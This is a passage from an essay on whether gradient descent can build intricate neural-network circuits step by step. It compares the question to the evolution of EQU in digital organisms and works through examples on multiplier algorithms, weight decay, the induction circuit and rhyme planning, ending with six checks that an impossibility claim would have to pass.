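| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

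The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more variants on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded. Their failure does not prove that EQU could not evolve this way, since if each population had a 6% chance of success, all 50 would still fail about one time in twenty. But EQU was clearly much harder to evolve without rewards for simpler functions.

In one population, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function, so the program looked irreducibly complex by the ablation test. Yet its parent, which could not perform EQU, differed from it by a single mutation. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program performed. Twenty-seven of the 35 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of those had appeared before any program in the lineage could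 perform EQU.

No particular one of the eight simpler functions was necessary, since each was missing from the parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU. A researcher who had seen only one population might have concluded that the stages it went through were essential.

Both sides can cite this experiment. Behe's critics can point out that 23 populations built a function with many interdependent parts, while his defenders can note that 50 populations failed to do so when only the complete function was rewarded. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful. This is a good defence of the theory, but whether a particular system had useful precursors must be established separately. For a circuit, the corresponding question is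 whether the training data reward anything simpler, as they do in the staircase tasks.

### Mutation and gradients

Gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight before it moves any of them, so it does not search at random. In evolution, mutations occur regardless of whether they help, and selection then favours the organisms that reproduce most.

The difference is large when there are many weights. In a network with *n* weights, a small step in a random direction typically changes the loss by about 1/√n as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. With a million weights, that is a thousandth as much, and half of all random steps raise the loss. The best of 100 random steps would lower the loss only about 1/400 as much as the gradient step. Gradient descent can therefore build on effects that selection would probably miss.

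A network can also have a weak version of every part of a circuit at once, whereas an instruction in a digital organism is either present or absent.

Evolution has an advantage when the route to a mechanism passes through a worse state. In the population described above, the mutation just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had that combination of instructions, but the next mutation in their line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Reversing a harmful mutation also removed EQU in two other populations.

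An evolving population can get past harmful intermediate stages because it can survive while a few of its members get worse, and because one mutation can replace a whole instruction. Ordinary training changes a single set of weights in small steps, so even with noisy batches it is poorly suited to passing through stages where performance is much worse. This explanation therefore mostly does not carry over to networks, although the biological replies about lost supports and changed functions do.

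### Saphra's case for studying history

Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, that researchers often explain a finished network without looking at how it developed. She opens with the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once thought the nesting bird was honoured to raise the chick. Knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved makes it clear that the nesting bird is being exploited.

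She suggests that a structure in a trained network might be a leftover from an earlier stage or a side effect of training. It might also have depended on another structure forming first, or competed with another structure. A finished model can look the same in all these cases.

An example from her own work shows how this can change a conclusion. Her colleagues found that text classifiers trained from different random seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions of the loss surface, but one cluster could have been an earlier stage that slower models had not yet left. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, which supported the suspicion that they were trapped. Some other models, however, moved to the better cluster.

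Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. She cautions that observing training cannot establish what caused a change, which requires an intervention, just as researchers deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics to study resistance. She also says that some claims don't require evidence from earlier in training, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property of the text.

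Her recommendation is easy to follow when a model has public checkpoints, but it does not remove the bias of searching backwards from a finished circuit.

### From one multiplier to another

A commenter in an online forum, who compared networks to computer hardware, doubted that training could replace one working algorithm with another. The commenter could not see how a network could switch from a simple multiplier, built from a chain of adders, to Karatsuba's method, which uses fewer multiplications, without its loss rising along the way.

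Multiplying 47 by 62 shows the problem. Ordinary long multiplication needs four products of single digits:

- 4 × 6 = 24, which counts hundreds
- 4 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 50, which counts tens
- 7 × 2 = 14, which counts units

The answer to 47 × 62 is 2,400 + 500 + 14 = 2,914. Karatsuba's method also calculates the 24 and the 14, but gets the 50 by calculating (4 + 7) × (6 + 2) = 88 and subtracting 24 and 14. A multiplier that had switched to this new product but did not yet subtract would use 88 tens instead of 50 and get 3,294.

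The reply in the forum was that a large network does not have to convert one algorithm into the other. It can contain both and combine their outputs:

output = (1 − s) × simple multiplier + s × Karatsuba

If both are correct, the output is 2,914 for every value of *s*, so the network can move from one to the other without the loss rising. The reply also included the more general point that, with so many weights, some direction will almost always lower the loss.

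The commenter was not convinced by either point. Trained weights are not independent of each other, so having many of them does not guarantee a way to lower the loss. A memory chip has millions of connections, yet changing any single one makes it worse. Moving *s* from 0 to 1 only removes the old algorithm from a network that already has both, so it does not explain how the new one formed.

The last point is harder to answer because if the simple multiplier is already perfect, the error is zero and building another can't reduce it. Karatsuba's method would have to form before the simple multiplier was perfect, or be favored for another reason, such as needing smaller weights.

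Weight decay could provide that reason, but it can also create an obstacle. Suppose each algorithm is a product of K equal parts, and the new one provides a share *s* of the output. Its parts then have size s^(1/K), and the sum of their squares is K × s^(2/K). Here is the total for both algorithms if the new one needs 20% less for the same output:

| Share from the new algorithm | Two parts each | Three parts each |
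|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 1.96 | 3.31 |
| 50% | 1.80 | 3.40 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 2.88 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 2.40 |

With two parts, every small shift towards the new algorithm reduces the total size of the weights. With three, the total rises before it falls, so weight decay pushes the network back to the old algorithm, even though the completed new one would have a smaller total. The answers stay correct throughout, so the reply is right about the prediction error. But the commenter's barrier can still exist in the full quantity that training minimises, which also includes the penalty on weights.

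Real networks do not always meet this barrier. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, the rotation circuit grew while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers, and the sum of squared weights fell. This is the best evidence that a new algorithm can grow beside an old one and then replace it. It does not show that the same would happen with two multipliers, since memorised answers need many more weights than a general rule.

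A network can also learn two solutions at the same time when neither is perfect. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum post from a summer 2023 research programme, describes a network trained on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern had the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both, at comparable rates.

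According to the post, the second solution is still worth having because it lowers the loss. Suppose each solution recognises 90% of images with certainty and guesses among ten labels on the rest, and the two fail independently. Either alone has a loss of 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. Together they guess on only 1% of images, and the loss is 0.023. The researchers found a difference of about this size when they moved the weights in a direction that disabled one solution and kept the other.

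The experiment used two tasks designed to be about equally hard, so its result may not apply when one solution is much harder than the other. Neither solution replaced the other, which supports the claim that two solutions can coexist, but only the modular addition result shows one solution replacing another.

The post also predicts that training will favour several shallow circuits over one deep one. If two circuits each need ten yes-or-no settings and each is useful alone, a random search has about 1,000 combinations to try for each circuit. If one circuit needs all 20 settings at once, the search has about a million. Gradient descent is not a random search, but the comparison suggests that a circuit that looks intricate may consist of simpler ones that each lowered the loss.

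### Planning ahead in rhymes

Researchers found some of the most intricate circuits by studying models that had finished training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. After the first line of a couplet, the model activates features for words that could end the second line. Changing these features changes the ending, and often the words that lead up to it.

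This circuit seems to need at least two parts, one that chooses a rhyme early and another that steers the line towards it. The first appears useless without the second. But the study examined how the finished model works, so it provides no evidence on whether the parts formed together.

A model could plausibly learn in gradual steps to choose a rhyme at the start of a line. A model that recognises rhymes can predict the last word of a line better, even if it does not represent that word until it reaches the end. If it represents the rhyme one word earlier, it can also predict the second-to-last word a little better. For example, if the previous line ended in "night", "pale" or "bright" is more likely to come before "light" than before "sight". Choosing the rhyme at each earlier position could add another small benefit, until the model makes the choice at the start of the line.

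Researchers could test this conjecture on training checkpoints. If it is right, features for the rhyme should at first affect only the last word of the line, and should affect the words before it only later in training. If the early choice of a rhyme and its effect on the whole line instead appear at the same checkpoint, with no useful rhyme prediction before that, the intricacy argument would be more plausible. Claude's checkpoints are not public, so outside researchers would first have to find a similar circuit in an open model.

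### What such a claim has to show

A claim that training could not have built a circuit step by step has to pass six checks:

1. **The set of parts is minimal.** The circuit fails without any one of them, and no other part is doing some of the work.
2. **There is no partial credit at half strength.** Neither some of the parts alone nor weak versions of all of them lower the loss.
3. **No part had an earlier use.** This includes uses on other kinds of text.
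4. **There is no simpler route.** The model could not have done the task with fewer parts, or started with an easier method.
5. **The checkpoints are dense.** They are close enough together to reveal intermediate forms.
6. **The result holds for several seeds.** One run may have taken an unusual path.

Ablating one part at a time is not enough for the first check. One of the digital organisms seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand. Some of its instructions could substitute for each other, so disabling one at a time did not reveal all the instructions involved. The induction circuit has the same problem in some larger Pythia models, where Dong found that no single head was necessary by the end of training.

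The induction circuit fails the second check. In the invented example at the start, two heads at half their final strength already give the right position 36% of the attention, up from 1%. A test that removes whole parts would miss this partial benefit. Edelman and colleagues' simplified model supports the same conclusion for early training.

Researchers could run this check on a real model by scaling down the outputs of all the circuit's parts together and measuring the loss. But the rest of a fully trained model has adapted to the full-strength circuit, so a scaled-down version may look less useful than it was during training. Repeating the test at early checkpoints would reduce this problem.

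The result of the third check depends on the data. The claim fails for language models, because previous-token heads are useful on ordinary text, but it passes for the random sequences that Nanda and colleagues used. The circuit still formed on those sequences, so passing this check does not show that a circuit is impossible to build.

The induction circuit does better on part of the fourth check, because ordinary transformers with one attention layer do not learn it. Its two layers are therefore necessary in roughly the sense of Behe's revised definition. But when Olsson and colleagues let every head mix neighbouring keys, a one-layer model could perform the same function, so the necessary parts depend on the architecture. Models can also start with an easier method, such as counting tokens.

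The evidence on the fifth check is much better for small models than for Pythia, whose public checkpoints have a gap around the time its induction heads form. Xu's comparison of three larger models does not pass the sixth check because it has only one run of each, and results can vary widely between runs. In populations of digital organisms that started out identical, for example, the number of mutated generations before EQU first appeared ranged from 51 to 721.

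Passing all six checks would not prove that training could never build the circuit. In sparse parity, knowing only some of the relevant bits does not improve predictions, yet networks learn small versions of the task. A claim of impossibility also needs an estimate of how long training would take and a reason to think the model was not trained for that long.
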